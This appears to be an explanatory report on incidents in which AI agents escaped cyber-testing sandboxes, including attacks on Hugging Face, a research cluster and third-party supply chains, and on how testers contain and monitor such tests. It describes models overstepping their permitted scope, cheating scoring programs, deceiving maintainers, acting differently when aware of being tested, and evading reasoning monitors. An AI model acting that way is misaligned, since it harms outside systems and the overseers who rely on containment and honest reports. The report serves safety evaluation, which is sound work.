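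This makes an honest misunderstanding a less convincing explanation, but doesn't rule it out. The people in the new experiments were simulated, and a model's answer to a direct question may not reflect what it took into account while attacking. The finding also complicates monitoring, because someone reading a model's reasoning may dismiss an attack if the model has written that nothing is real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model mentions a simulation.

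### What OpenAI and AISI changed

OpenAI stopped using the research model that had led the attack and paused some other training, which contributed to the delay of GPT-6 Astra. It told the software's vendor about a flaw the agents had used and began building stronger barriers around its tests. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning. When the monitoring raises one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for clarification when a task seems impossible.

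Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents their findings. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task, and that they then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the report.

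But OpenAI had asked the reviewers to look only at 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes. This left out the missed warnings in May and June and the end of an attack on OpenAI's own systems, in which the agents gained full control of a research cluster on 19 July. The review is therefore much better evidence about the agents than about why OpenAI's staff let them continue.

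AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing after making three changes with support from the NCSC. It had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments. In August it had said testers would have to justify internet access each time, and that it would add checks that a task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. AISI (2026) now says a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. It also announced plans for an independent review by METR.

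Australian government guidance published in November, *Securing AI testing environments*, similarly warns against relying only on instructions or a model's built-in safeguards. It advises testers to limit an agent's access, use credentials they can quickly revoke, and rehearse an emergency shutdown.

### Do newer models stay within scope?

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test from some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and hid a second copy of the answer in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden systems in 55.4% of cases. GPT-6 Astra never did, even though it solved the assigned task legitimately in only 1.3% of cases. This is good evidence that Astra had improved in this kind of situation, but the test covered only two planted services, and OpenAI warns that it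 provides limited evidence about other tasks.

AISI got a less reassuring result when it tested Astra on difficult simulated hacking tasks in which earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed to be available by accident. Astra took malicious actions outside the intended scope, including supply-chain attacks, in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. AISI reported in September that Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

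Clear instructions therefore help a great deal, but testers can't rely on them alone. At a rate of 0.4%, 122 independent runs would still have about a 39% chance of including at least one such attack. Astra often tried to ask for permission, but in some runs it went ahead after receiving only automated replies, even when its reasoning had identified them as automated.

Both results can be right, because a model may learn to leave the testers' infrastructure alone without learning to do the same for strangers' software. A model's awareness that it is being tested could also affect either result. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests, and that Anthropic and AISI disagreed on whether the cause was better training or the models' recognition that they were being tested.

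### Containment against realism

Real attackers have access to the internet and real targets. A tester who removes both protects outsiders, but can no longer observe everything an attacker could do with the model. Each of the main compromises sacrifices something different, and most can still fail.

| Arrangement | What the test loses | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated internet | Real software and real people's reactions | The model notices the imitation and behaves differently |
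| Approved connections only | Tools, information and routes that are not on the list | The model misuses a connection it is allowed to have |
| Open internet with live monitoring | The rest of any run that the monitor stops | The alarm comes after the harm |
| Offline design | Online research, new tools and outside targets | A mistake connects the test to the internet |

AISI tested Astra on a simulated internet, where other AI models generated the responses to its actions. This let AISI study attacks on maintainers without involving real ones. But Astra sometimes noticed inaccuracies in the simulation, and a simulated maintainer may be easier or harder to fool than a real one.

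Testers can limit a model to approved connections and still let it download ordinary tools. This works best when they know in advance what the task requires, but they often don't if they want to see whether the model can find a new route. OpenAI's sandboxes had only a limited connection for installing software, and the isolation still failed.

Open access with live monitoring is the most realistic arrangement, but the safety of outsiders then depends on how quickly someone reacts. The agents at Hugging Face averaged nearly 300 actions an hour. At that rate, they would take about 150 more actions in the 30 minutes that OpenAI's staff have to check a severe alert. Automatic blocking is faster, but it may stop legitimate parts of a test and make the model look less capable than it is.

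An offline test is the easiest to justify in principle, provided it really is offline. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests built by one outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts but missed the fourth, from January 2026, until August. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

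Irregular made a similar mistake in tests of OpenAI models. A fictional target had the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real one. Telling a model it is offline can make such a mistake worse, because the model then has good reason to treat everything it finds as part of the exercise.

The best arrangement depends on the test. Testers who want to know whether a model can build an exploit lose fairly little by supplying the tools and working offline. To find out whether it would deceive a maintainer, they need someone for it to deceive, and a simulated person is the only acceptable choice unless a real one has agreed. AISI seems to have reached a similar conclusion about its own tests, since Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that internet access is no longer standard in them.

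### Did the tests reveal a danger or create it?

There is a strong case that the test conditions produced much of the behaviour. Both OpenAI and AISI told models to attack something and removed the usual safeguards, and many of the tasks were impossible or seemed to be. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could reduce models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym tests more than a hundredfold. Its technical report called the incident an "outlier scenario" that resulted from impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. On this view, the incidents are weak evidence of how these models would behave on an ordinary job for a customer.

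However, the test didn't create the tendency to cheat. OpenAI's review found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system and unauthorised messages between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* also objects that the supposedly unusual factors caused one another, since agents stuck on impossible tasks had good reason to look for help. Hard tasks and incomplete instructions also occur outside tests. An engineer who asks an agent to fix a hospital's booking site may not realise that the task is impossible, and probably won't think to forbid the agent from inventing people.

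The test conditions therefore explain much of why the models misbehaved as often as they did, but not why they were disposed to misbehave at all. The rates can't be applied to ordinary use, where safeguards are on and few tasks involve attacking anything. They are more relevant to criminal use, because criminals may remove the safeguards from a downloadable model and have no reason to tell it to leave outsiders alone.

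The Hugging Face incident is also stronger evidence of ability than most results from a range, because the agents broke into a working company that had not prepared for the test. But they had far more computing power than most criminals could afford, and Hugging Face stopped them. In AISI's case, a test without internet access would have shown how far Mythos 5 got through the range, but not that it would try to deceive a maintainer.
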